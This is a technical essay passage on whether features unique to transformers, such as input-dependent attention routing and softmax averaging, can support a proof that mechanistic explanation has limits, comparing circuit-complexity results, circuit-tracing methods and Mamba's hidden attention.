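# Can features unique to transformers support a limit on explanation? Attention routing, residual composition and circuit complexity

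## What a limit on explanation is, and what would make it special to transformers

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence, usually a text cut into small pieces, and predicts the next piece. Researchers at Google introduced the design in 2017, and most large language models use it or a close relative. Interpretability research tries to explain how such networks produce their outputs. Researchers know every weight (the numbers set by training), can repeat any run exactly and can alter any value midway, but they still do not understand the system, an odd situation that *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes at length.

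More work may close that gap, but a few researchers have tried to prove that part of it will always remain. Such a proof needs premises about the networks. The limit would be a fact about complexity in general if those premises held for every large learned computation. If they held only for transformers, the limit might not apply to another architecture, and the choice of architecture could then affect how much of a network people can understand.

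### The parts of a transformer

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a learned vector for each one. From then on every token position has a running vector, and researchers call these running vectors the residual stream. The model passes them through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the work of layer $k$ as

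$$H'_k = H_{k-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_k(H_{k-1}), \qquad H_k = H'_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k(H'_k),$$

where $H_k$ holds the residual-stream vectors of all positions after layer $k$. Both parts add their output to the stream and neither replaces what was there. The formula simplifies (it omits the steps that rescale the vectors, for example), but most openly available model families fit it.

The attention part consists of several heads that run side by side. A head has four learned matrices. From the vector $h_i$ at position $i$ it computes a query $q_i = W_Q h_i$, and from the vector at each position $j$ a key $k_j = W_K h_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V h_j$. The match between query and key decides how much position $i$ draws from position $j$:

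$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j.$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the query vector, and the sums stop at $i$ because a model that predicts the next token may use only the current and earlier positions. The fraction on the left is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2 and 0 become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The weights $a_{ij}$ form the attention pattern. Training fixes the matrices, but the pattern varies with the text because the queries and keys depend on it.

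An MLP layer computes $W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(W_{\text{in}} h + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$, where $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of the vector $\phi(W_{\text{in}} h + b_{\text{in}})$ is a neuron. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by another matrix and applies softmax again, which gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To write text, a program uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

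### Causal and post-hoc explanation

People use "explanation" to mean two different things, and a toy network in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates both. The network takes two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Six components compute $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and $x_2 \oplus x_2$, where $\oplus$ (exclusive or) gives 1 when its two inputs differ. The network outputs the $\oplus$ of all six. Equal terms cancel, so the output always equals $x_2$.

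"The network outputs $x_2$" is a post-hoc explanation, meaning an account fitted to behaviour. It is correct on all four possible inputs, but it doesn't predict what happens when an experimenter sets $x_1$ to 1 and forces the second component to 0. One of the cancellations then fails, and the output flips to the opposite of $x_2$. An account that lists the six components and how they cancel does predict this. It is a causal explanation, meaning one that describes the internal steps and can be tested by intervening on them.

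Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the difference in terms of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values also match the model's, layer by layer. *Mechanistic* interpretability, the branch that seeks causal explanations, aims for explanatory faithfulness. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), the question is how a system computes as well as what it computes.

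In practice the distinction is less clear. Neurons in an MLP layer tend to respond to many unrelated things, so researchers train a second, sparser network to imitate part of the model and base the explanation on that network. The second network is a surrogate, a simpler stand-in for the original, so the causal explanation is only as accurate as the imitation. Ladner and Althoff tested this by replacing a single word in a sentence with a synonym and comparing the surrogate's 20 most active features before and after. For one surrogate of the small model GPT-2, the overlap at the worst layer fell to 0.27, where 1 would mean identical sets; after a full paraphrase it was 0.05. Some of that change comes from the model itself, whose next-token prediction changed for 21% of the one-word swaps.

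### The form of an explanation bound

An explanation bound is a theorem that no explanation of a stated kind, within a stated size or cost, matches a model to a stated accuracy. It has four parts: a class of models $\mathcal{M}$, an explanation language $\mathcal{L}$ (the set of objects that may count as explanations), a cost measure with a budget $B$, and a tolerated error $\varepsilon$. In symbols,

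$$\exists M \in \mathcal{M}\;\; \forall E \in \mathcal{L}: \quad \mathrm{cost}(E) \le B \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{error}(M, E) > \varepsilon.$$

A bound that begins with "there exists" concerns the worst model in the class, and the models people train may be much easier to explain. A theorem about every model in the class, or about typical ones, would be stronger and harder to prove.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a bound whose four parts are unusually explicit. Their class contains every AI system that a computer can run. An explanation is any string from which a fixed program can calculate the system's output probabilities to any precision, and its cost is its length. For every input $x$ and output $y$ they show

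$$-\log Q(y \mid x) + L|e| + 2\log(L|e|+1) \;\ge\; C(y \mid x) + c.$$

$Q(y \mid x)$ is the probability the system assigns to $y$ given $x$, $|e|$ is the length of the explanation of its behaviour on $x$, $L$ is the maximum code length per character, and $c$ is a constant. $C(y \mid x)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces $y$ from $x$.

The argument is based on data compression. Anyone who has the explanation can calculate the probabilities, and then needs only about $-\log Q(y \mid x)$ more symbols to identify $y$. The explanation and these symbols together describe $y$, so they cannot be much shorter than its shortest description. If the right answers are complex and the system gives them high probability, the explanation has to be long. The bound also covers internal states, since one can append them to the output and the same argument applies.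 It gives no usable number for any particular model, because nobody can compute the right-hand side in practice.

Altering any of the four parts can make a bound like this false or trivial. The easiest to alter is the language. A model's weights, together with the code that runs them, are a complete and perfectly accurate explanation of the model, but a useless one, since they are what people wanted explained. A bound is therefore false if its language allows the weights and its budget is large enough to hold them. If the language permits only the words "yes" and "no", the bound is true, but for reasons that have nothing to do with the model.

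Cheng's argument in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) fails because it sets no limit on the length of an explanation. Cheng reasons that a full explanation would be a set of human-readable rules, that such a set would amount to an expert system (a program of hand-written if-then rules, popular in the 1980s), and that expert systems are weaker than language models, so no full explanation exists. But the historical record covers rule books that people managed to write by interviewing experts. A rule book of unlimited length could spell out the arithmetic of the weights line by line and match the model exactly.

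The class of models matters as much. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work on finding the smallest set of input features whose alteration would change a prediction. That work shows that an algorithm can do this in polynomial time for decision trees, but that the problem is NP-hard for neural networks, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it in general unless P equals NP. The task can also make a bound trivial. Suzuki and Wang point out that if the task is to copy the input, it is easy to build a perfect system with a one-line explanation.

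Their theorem covers only completely faithful explanations, and they leave approximate ones to future work. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) does treat approximation, for functions whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in input. The complexity of explaining these functions grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, but only polynomially as the tolerated error $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Setting $\varepsilon$ also requires choosing how to measure error. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that one can interpret a network only at a chosen precision and under a chosen measure of precision, and that both depend on what the explanation is for. For example, an explanation precise enough for steering a model may be too coarse to guarantee its safety.

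### Three tests for a premise

A feature of transformers can support a limit on explanation that is special to them only if it passes three tests.

*Truth* means that the premise holds for real transformers. Theorists often study idealised versions with unlimited numerical precision, or with attention that picks out exactly one position. A theorem about these versions may not apply to a model that runs in 16-bit arithmetic.

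*Bearing* concerns whether the bound follows from the premise. A feature can make a network tedious to describe, or cause one method of describing it to fail, without supporting any theorem about explanations in general.

*Specificity* requires that other large learned computations lack the feature. The natural comparison is with state-space models such as Mamba, which process a sequence token by token and carry a fixed-size state from one token to the next. Older recurrent networks and image models are also relevant comparisons.

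Suzuki and Wang's bound follows from the premise that a computer can run the system. This is true of every transformer, but it is equally true of every other AI system, so the premise isn't specific to transformers. Meeting one test can also make another harder to meet. Theorists gain specificity by describing the attention mechanism in exact mathematical terms, and such descriptions tend to idealise it.

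### Limits that already hold for neural networks in general

A new bound must be compared with what has already been proved without reference to attention. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) contains the most detailed results on causal explanation, for networks made only of MLP layers. It defines a circuit as a subset of the neurons and the connections among them. Many mechanistic researchers hope that a small circuit is responsible for each behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues expressed the search for each kind of circuit that researchers look for as a precise computational problem, and worked out how hard each problem is. A query is local if the circuit must have the right property on known inputs, and global if it must have it on every possible input.

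| What the query asks for | Local version | Global version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sufficient circuit: a set of limited size that reproduces the output on its own | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Ablation: a small set whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Clamping: a small set that changes the output when held at a fixed value | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Patching: a small set that carries over the output of another run when its activations are copied in | NP-complete | NP-hard |
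| Necessary circuit: a small set that overlaps every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Robustness: whether the output survives the removal of any few neurons from a given set | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Concept neurons: neurons active on one group of inputs and quiet on another | Polynomial time | Open |
| Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit: a sufficient set of any size with one neuron known to be indispensable | Polynomial time | Open |

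NP-complete problems are the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. A proposed local circuit is easy to check by running it on the known input and comparing its output with the model's. Checking a global circuit would require doing this for all inputs, which raises the complexity of the sufficient-circuit problem to Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains NP and is probably larger. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference partly explains the familiar problem of circuits that pass every test on a dataset but fail outside it.

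Most of these queries remain hard even when an approximate answer is enough. For the first five in the table, the hardness results rule out five kinds of approximation. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or bring the ratio of its size to the smallest arbitrarily close to 1, and three kinds of probabilistic algorithm also fail. The hardness remains when the network's depth, largest weight or number of outputs is treated as small.

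Relaxing the question itself does make the problem easier. In the toy network above, the first five components form a quasi-minimal circuit because they reproduce the output together but fail to if the first one is removed. A fast algorithm may therefore return all five, though the first component alone would be enough. Popular circuit-finding methods delete one component at a time and keep the deletion if little changes. Adolfi and colleagues suspect that when these methods succeed, it is because they are solving this easier problem.

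These theorems limit the search for an explanation. The whole network is always a sufficient circuit, but the theorems leave open whether a small one exists, and they do not rule out guessing it. They are also worst-case results. Adolfi and colleagues allow that trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, though they read the evidence so far as suggesting otherwise. Hadad and colleagues found circuits with proven guarantees in standard image models, using software that verifies a network's behaviour over a continuous range of inputs. Their algorithm for finding circuits from which no single component can be removed needs at most on the order of $n^2$ checks for a network of $n$ components, but each check may take a lot of computation.

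The hardness result extends to transformers because they contain MLP layers. A method that always found the smallest sufficient set of neurons in any transformer would have to handle transformers whose attention heads contribute nothing, leaving the MLP layers to do all the computation. This argument applies to circuits made of neurons. The proofs don't establish whether the problem is also hard for circuits made of whole attention heads, which researchers often use. The result also extends to any other architecture with MLP layers, including image networks and many state-space models, so it fails the test of specificity however well it does on the other two tests.

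Some limits on post-hoc explanation apply to many types of model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of methods that score each input feature, including the widely used SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model's output responds to a change in one feature. The proof requires only that the class of models be rich enough to contain certain piecewise linear functions, a condition ordinary neural networks meet. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) is more general, proving that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are correlated. Its only premise is that equally good models can differ in which features matter, and it makes no assumption about the type of model.

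A transformer-specific bound has to add to this, for example by showing that some query stays hard after the MLP layers are removed, or that attention makes a query harder than the MLP layers already make it. It would also need an argument that the bound does not apply to rival architectures.

### The missing theorem

As of December 2026, no published theorem appears to derive the impossibility of causal explanation from premises that are true only of transformers. The relevant work is scattered across complexity theory, software verification and interpretability, so one may have gone unnoticed. Practitioners report obstacles that better methods could overcome. For example, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that an analysis may find one internal pathway behind a behaviour and miss others, and that most circuit-finding methods explain a single generated token, while the behaviours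 of interest unfold over many.

The nearest thing to the missing theorem may be a result on verification. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the problem of deciding whether a given transformer encoder (a variant that outputs a verdict on a whole sequence) accepts at least one input. No algorithm can solve this problem for all the idealised encoders that theorists usually study. The problem becomes decidable when numbers have a fixed width, as they do in real models, so the undecidability result fails the test of truth. Even with fixed-width numbers, the problem is NEXPTIME-hard in some settings, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it.

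Because it is hard to decide whether such an encoder accepts any input, no fast procedure can translate every such encoder into an equivalent explanation in a language where that question is easy. Such a procedure would make the question easy for the encoders too. But the explanation here is post-hoc, since it only has to match which inputs the encoder accepts, and a researcher could still give a correct causal account of how the encoder handles any particular input. Once the hardness is granted, the argument also makes no use of attention, so it applies equally to any other class of models whose acceptance question is as hard.

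## Attention that selects its sources anew for each input

A limit specific to transformers would have to rely on attention, and the most obvious property to use is input-dependent routing, in which a transformer computes from the input which positions exchange information. In an MLP layer, by contrast, training fixes which numbers feed into which. Causal explanations usually take the form of a diagram of components joined by arrows, and such a diagram seems a poor fit for a system whose connections change with the input.

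### One lookup, step by step

Key-value lookup is a simple task that depends on this property. The input is a list of key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, and the model should output that key's value. For example, after "cherry steel mango wood elder iron mango", it should output "wood". Suppose each word is one token and a head in an earlier layer has copied every word to the position after it, so the vector at "wood" also encodes that "mango" came just before. A later head can then do the lookup in three steps.

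1. *Scores.* From the vector at the last position the head computes a query that encodes "mango". From the vector at each of the seven positions it computes a key that encodes the word copied there. Suppose that a match between query and key gives a score of 6 and a mismatch gives 0. Only the position of "wood" scores 6.
2. *Softmax.* Since $e^6$ is about 403 and $e^0$ is 1, "wood" receives a weight of 403/409, or about 0.985. Each of the other six positions receives about 0.0024.
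3. *Weighted sum.* The head adds up the seven value vectors in these proportions. The result is almost exactly the vector for "wood", which the head writes into the residual stream at the last position.

If the last word is "cherry", the same matrices give the score of 6 to "steel", and the answer changes. Researchers call this two-head arrangement induction, and it appears in many language models.

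For any given pattern of weights, the head is a linear function of the vectors it reads:

$$\mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V h_j .$$

If the $a_{ij}$ stay constant, doubling every $h_j$ doubles the output, and adding two inputs adds their outputs. All the nonlinearity comes from the attention pattern. Each score is proportional to $h_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K h_j$, which multiplies one input vector by another, and softmax then exponentiates the scores.

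In the lookup example, suppose a researcher records the attention pattern on the "mango" prompt, freezes it, and changes the last word to "cherry". In the frozen head, the last position contributes to its own output with a weight of only 0.0024, so the output hardly changes and the answer is still "wood". The real head switches to "steel". A diagram of the recorded pattern is therefore correct for the original prompt but wrong when one word changes.

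### Counting the wirings

This suggests a candidate bound on explanation, namely that no single fixed wiring diagram explains an attention head on all inputs. In the simplest case, each position draws on exactly one position, either itself or an earlier one. Position 1 then has one option, position 2 has two, and position $n$ has $n$, so there are $1 \times 2 \times \dots \times n = n!$ possible wirings. For ten positions that is 3,628,800. A single head can produce all of them, for instance if each token specifies the position to read from, the queries encode that position, and the keys encode their own positions.

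A diagram with one fixed arrow into each position correctly describes only one of these wirings. If the explanation language contains only such diagrams, the bound holds however large the budget is.

The reply is to draw every allowed arrow at once and put a selector gate on each. Ten positions have 10 × 11 / 2 = 55 allowed pairs of a position and its source, so the diagram needs 55 gates. A gate passes the source's value along only when it is open, and a comparison of the scores opens one gate per position. The diagram is the same for every input, and each of the 3,628,800 wirings is one setting of its gates. The gap between the number of wirings and the number of gates grows with length and with the number of heads. For 100 positions, there are about $10^{158}$ wirings but only 5,050 gates. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads, so ten tokens need 7,920 gates, while there are more than $10^{944}$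 combinations of wirings.

The diagram now needs a rule for when each gate opens. That rule is the comparison of queries with keys, which uses the same two matrices on every input. One might still object that the gates hide the difficulty in this rule, which may be hard to put into human terms. But the difficulty would then come from having to interpret a learned function, as it does with MLP layers, and not from the change in sources.

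So the bound holds only if the explanation language excludes selection, and there is little reason to exclude it. Engineers draw selectors in circuit diagrams as a standard part called a multiplexer, and they can explain a memory chip even though it returns the contents of a different cell for each address.

The premise is also not strictly true, because softmax gives every position a weight above zero, apart from rounding. Each position therefore draws on all earlier ones on every input, and only the strengths vary. The count of $n!$ applies to idealised attention that picks one position, or to real attention once someone has chosen a threshold below which connections are ignored.

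The number of separate diagrams needed to explain a real model depends on a similar choice. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, studied how the transformer Gemma-2-2B adds two numbers of one to eight digits, which gives 64 combinations of lengths. For each combination, Sun scored about 79,000 connections between components by how much the model's performance changed without them, and compared the rankings. If two combinations count as sharing a circuit when their rank correlation is at least 0.4, all 64 belong to one family. At 0.6 there are about five families, and as the threshold approaches 1, every combination forms its own. These circuits are averages over many sums, so they are coarser than attention patterns, but they show how much the number of "different" explanations depends on the tolerated error.

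### A causal graph that stays the same

The selector reply also applies to causal models. A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a list of the others that directly determine it. If the only variables are the vectors at each position, the graph has an arrow from the fourth position to the last for the "mango" prompt and from the second position to the last for the "cherry" prompt, so the causal structure seems to change with the input.

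The change disappears when the attention weights become variables too:

$$a_{ij} = f_{ij}(h_1, \dots, h_i), \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V h_j .$$

Arrows now run from the vectors to the weights, and from both to the output. This graph is the same for every input, but whether a particular arrow makes a difference depends on the input. When $a_{ij}$ is close to zero, a change in the value vector at position $j$ has almost no effect on the output at position $i$.

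Statisticians call this context-specific independence, meaning that two variables are independent for some values of a third and dependent for others. For example, whether a laptop runs depends on its battery charge only when it is unplugged. One diagram with arrows from the battery, the socket and the plug describes both situations, and the laptop's behavior still has a causal explanation even though its source of power varies.

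Treating the weights as variables also makes the explanation testable by intervention, as a causal explanation should be. If an experimenter forces all of the last position's weight onto "steel", the model above predicts the answer "steel". The model also covers an effect that the frozen diagram misses. Changing the vector at "steel" can alter that position's key and so raise or lower its weight, which means the change can affect the answer even if the weight was close to zero before.

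### What circuit tracing leaves out and what it recovers

The most influential recent method for tracing circuits initially froze attention. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a surrogate for a model's MLP layers, with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They then drew an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the surrogate's errors and the possible outputs, and its edges are the linear effects of one node on another. The effects are linear because the method holds the attention patterns at their values on that prompt. The graph therefore shows what information moved between positions, but not why it moved.

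In one test, the text mentions an Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph correctly shows a direct edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it leaves out the induction, in which attention went to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. The graph for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended has the same gap. It traces the answer "B" to the "B" in the list of options but doesn't show how the model picked that option. Ameisen and colleagues report that this omission makes the graphs essentially useless for many prompts.

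Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of the gap. They wrote the residual-stream vector at each position as a sum of feature vectors $u_s$ with activations $x_s$, plus a bias and an error. Leaving those two aside, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ (before scaling) becomes

$$h_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K h_j \;\approx\; \sum_{s,t} x_s^{(i)} x_t^{(j)}\; u_s^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, u_t .$$

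Each term pairs one feature at the query position with one at the key position, and a researcher can rank the pairs by size. The method also computes how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph.

For the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads scored names in general highly, and names of aunts and uncles higher still. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from these heads' keys, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and produced generic aunts' names. For the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to features that mark a correct answer, and interventions on those features supported this account.

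The choice of route can even be the main part of the computation. Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. In both cases information flows from the word "banana", and the features there do not clearly explain the difference. But different heads carry the information. One group attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another does when it doesn't. When Kamath and colleagues replaced "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads, attention shifted from one group to the other and the answer flipped to "no". Freezing the attention pattern would hide this step, even though the step has a short explanation.

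The method explains attention scores, but the pattern results from competition among the scores of all positions, so a researcher still has to look through the other positions by hand to learn why a head did not attend to them. Reconstruction errors also remain, and they kept the group from finding out how the "correct answer" features arise.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, account for the competition between positions for attention. They start from one head's attention to one position and split the vectors that feed it into contributions from earlier components. They then remove the largest contributions one by one, recomputing the softmax over all positions each time, until the attention weight on that position falls below a threshold. The method needs only one run of the model and no surrogate, but it does not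 trace how MLP layers produce their contributions. The share of contributions with a clear meaning also varies by model. Short descriptions written and judged by language models passed a statistical test for 63% of contributions in GPT-2 Small but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

The method traces a new circuit for every prompt, so it shows directly how much circuits vary. Franco and colleagues used sentences that introduce two people, name one of them again as the giver of an object, and stop where the other's name belongs. They varied the order of the names and used 15 wordings. The circuits of GPT-2 Small fell into two clean clusters, according to which name came first. A head that copies the missing name to the end takes part in both, but it receives different signals. In one cluster, the signals mark the name as the second item of a pair. In the other, they are more general cues about sentence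 structure. The circuits of Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, formed more clusters, each small, that followed the wording. This is one narrow task in small models, but the circuits varied in an orderly way, with no sign of a separate mechanism for each of $n!$ wirings.

Training also affects how much routing there is to explain. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), a GPT-2 model with sparse attention needed 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than the ordinary model to account for 90% of the attention effects in its attribution graphs. Some tracing methods still use a surrogate for the MLP layers but not for attention, as *Cross-Layer TopK* did in November 2026.

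### Gating within a position and routing between positions

Many other networks become linear once certain switches are set, and in many of them the input sets the switches. A layer of 22 ReLU neurons, each either on or off, has up to $2^{22}$ = 4,194,304 on-off patterns, more than the number of wirings in the ten-position example. (It reaches this maximum only if its input has at least 22 dimensions.) The layer computes a different linear function for each pattern. If a change of active connections were enough to rule out explanation, most image classifiers of the 2010s would be unexplainable too.

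A defender of the premise could answer that a ReLU neuron switches what happens at one position but does not influence which other position the information comes from. This difference between gating within a position and routing between positions is real, but several designs without softmax attention over a text also route between positions to some degree.

| System | What the input controls | Routing between positions |
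| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU layer | Whether each neuron passes its value on | None |
| Mixture of experts | Which of several MLPs process a token | None |
| Convolution, or a state-space layer with constant matrices | Nothing in the mixing step | Fixed |
| LSTM | How much of each entry of the state survives, enters and leaves | Input-dependent, entry by entry |
| Graph attention | How much a node draws from each neighbour | Input-dependent, along given links |
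| Mamba | What enters the state, how fast it fades and what comes out | Input-dependent |
| Transformer attention | The weight of every available position | Input-dependent |

In a mixture of experts, a small network called a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs. Despite the router's name, this is gating within a position, because the token's information stays where it is. Graph attention networks work on linked data such as molecules. Each node weights each neighbour based on its own contents and the neighbour's. If every node were a neighbour of every other, this would essentially be an attention layer.

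The LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network from the 1990s, is a less obvious case. At each token it updates a state $c_t$ by the rule $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$, where $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry, $g_t$ is new content, and the gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ hold numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the text. Substituting the rule into itself gives

$$c_t = \sum_{j \le t} \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{t} f_k\Big) \odot i_j \odot g_j .$$

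How much of token $j$ remains at token $t$ therefore depends on the input. But a later token has no query to select one stored item by its content. It can only let entries of the state fade, or read some entries and not others.

### The hidden attention of Mamba

The comparison that matters most is with Mamba, since it competes with transformers at the same task. A state-space layer keeps a state $s_t$ and applies two rules at each token, $s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t$ and $y_t = C_t s_t$, where $x_t$ is the input and $y_t$ the output. In an earlier design, S4, the matrices are the same at every step. Mamba computes them from the text. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, substituted the first rule into itself and obtained

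$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \tilde\alpha_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad \tilde\alpha_{ij} = C_i \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} A_k\Big) B_j .$$

The output at each position is a weighted sum over the current and earlier positions, as in attention. $C_i$ corresponds to the query and $B_j$ to the key, an analogy that *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics* (2026) also draws. In S4 the matrices are constant, so the weight is $C A^{i-j} B$, which depends only on the distance between the two positions and not on the input.

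Mamba computes a step size for every token, and a state of a single number is enough to show the effect. A large step replaces most of the old state with the new token, while a step near zero leaves the state almost unchanged. With the same learned weights, the output at the third token of a text can come from either of the two earlier tokens. If the second and third tokens both have tiny steps, the output comes from the first. If the second token has a large step instead, it overwrites the first, and the output comes from the second.

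Ali and colleagues point out two differences from ordinary attention. Mamba has no softmax, so its weights need not be positive or add up to 1, and the product in the middle makes an earlier token's weight depend on every token in between. Neither difference makes Mamba easier to interpret. Each channel of a Mamba layer has its own hidden pattern, and a small vision model has 384 channels, while the comparable transformer has three heads. Counting each entry of the state separately as well, they find that Mamba produces about a thousand times as many attention matrices as a transformer. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) also places Mamba in an older family, as a degenerate case of a gated recurrent layer, so routing of this general kind is older than the transformer.

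### The same lookup in other architectures

A formula shows what a layer can do, but a trained network may not use the layer that way. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2024) compared features extracted from a small Mamba model and a Pythia transformer trained on the same text. It matched each Pythia feature to the Mamba feature that was active on the most similar inputs. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, so the change of architecture made little further difference.

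Wang and colleagues also found an induction circuit in Mamba. When token B follows token A, a short convolution (a fixed mixture of the last few tokens) merges the two and writes them into the state one position after B. When A appears again, the model retrieves B from the state. They describe this as the same algorithm as in transformers, though they compared the circuits only qualitatively.

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) found larger differences in a more controlled experiment, reported in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*. They trained small two-layer models from scratch to look up one key among 32 pairs. The best attention models gave the right answer a probability of 100%, and the best Mamba model 90%. To locate the mechanism, they corrupted the relevant key in the list and then restored the original vector at one position between the two layers. In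 the attention models, restoring it at the value's position recovered the answer, which means the first layer had stored the key there for the second to find. In most of the Mamba models, restoring it recovered the answer only at the position of the final query, because the first layer had already completed the lookup.

However, Mamba's mechanism varied with the task. Mamba failed at the original task without its short convolutions, but on a variant with tree-shaped data it learned without them and used the two-layer arrangement of the attention models. The architectures also differ in efficiency. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Mamba needs a longer context than a transformer before induction emerges. An explanation of one architecture may therefore fail for another, but in each case the same kinds of intervention revealed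 the mechanism.

Several recent open models are hybrids that combine a few softmax-attention layers with many recurrent ones, and two studies from late 2026 examine what each kind of layer contributes to a lookup. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave models from the Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 families eight key-value pairs and a question about one key. The softmax layer retrieved the value, but the recurrent layers just before it had built the query. In Qwen3.5-9B, they replaced the output of those recurrent layers at the last position with the output from a prompt about another key, and the model answered the other question in 97 to 99% of cases. They also replaced the recurrent layers of Granite models with those of Qwen models, which use a different kind of recurrence, and connected them with linear maps. Accuracy was at most 0.01 with the Granite layers removed and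 0.92 to 0.94 with the Qwen layers in their place. So in these models, part of the computation that selects the source takes place outside softmax attention, in a form that two architectures can share.

Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, asked whether recurrent layers can also do the retrieving. In the second version of Mamba, the hidden attention takes an especially simple form:

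$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} \Big(\prod_{r=s+1}^{t} a_r\Big)\,(C_t^\top B_s)\, x_s .$$

Here $C_t^\top B_s$ measures how well a query matches a key, and the product of the numbers $a_r$ makes older entries fade. The researchers used stories in which, say, a ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, and asked where the ball is. They replaced the memory in the recurrent layers after a hybrid's last attention layer with the memory from a story in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. This shifted the odds towards Alice's new place by factors of 1.3 to 2.7 in four of seven hybrids. When they also rearranged the list of facts in tests on two of these models, the answer followed Alice's name rather than her position in the list.

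The effect was too weak to change the model's first choice in an ordinary run, because the answer from attention was already well ahead. Two other hybrids with the same type of memory showed no such retrieval. Neither did RecurrentGemma-9B, whose state, like that of an LSTM, changes entry by entry and has no keys for a query to match. But where the retrieval did occur, layers without softmax attention selected their source by its content, in models that people use. Input-dependent routing therefore distinguishes a transformer from a convolution or S4, but not from its closest alternatives.

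## What softmax averaging cannot express and cannot reveal

Because softmax weights are positive and add up to 1, an attention head computes a weighted average of value vectors. Two theorems about such averages come closest to a limit on post-hoc explanation that is specific to transformers. The first is that no set of fixed scores for individual tokens can add up to a transformer's output, and the second is that a head's output does not determine which attention weights produced it.

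### An average does not change when a word repeats

Many explanations of text classifiers give each word a number. In a film review, "perfect" might score 1.5 and "worst" −1.5, and the total should match the classifier's log odds, the logarithm of the probability of "positive" divided by that of "negative". An explanation of this form is an additive model:

$$F(t_1, \dots, t_n) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(t_i).$$

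Here $b$ is an offset and $w_i(t)$ is the score of token $t$ at position $i$. In the simplest version, a token has the same score at every position.

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer without position embeddings (vectors that mark each token's position) cannot compute any additive model, except one that is constant or depends only on the first token. The proof compares the texts "perfect", "perfect perfect" and "perfect perfect perfect".

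1. Every copy of the word starts with the same vector, so all the keys are equal and all the attention scores are too.
2. Softmax divides the weight equally. Each copy gets 1 in the first text, 1/2 in the second and 1/3 in the third.
3. The value vectors are also equal. If each is $v$, the head returns $v$, then $\tfrac12 v + \tfrac12 v = v$, then $\tfrac13 v + \tfrac13 v + \tfrac13 v = v$.
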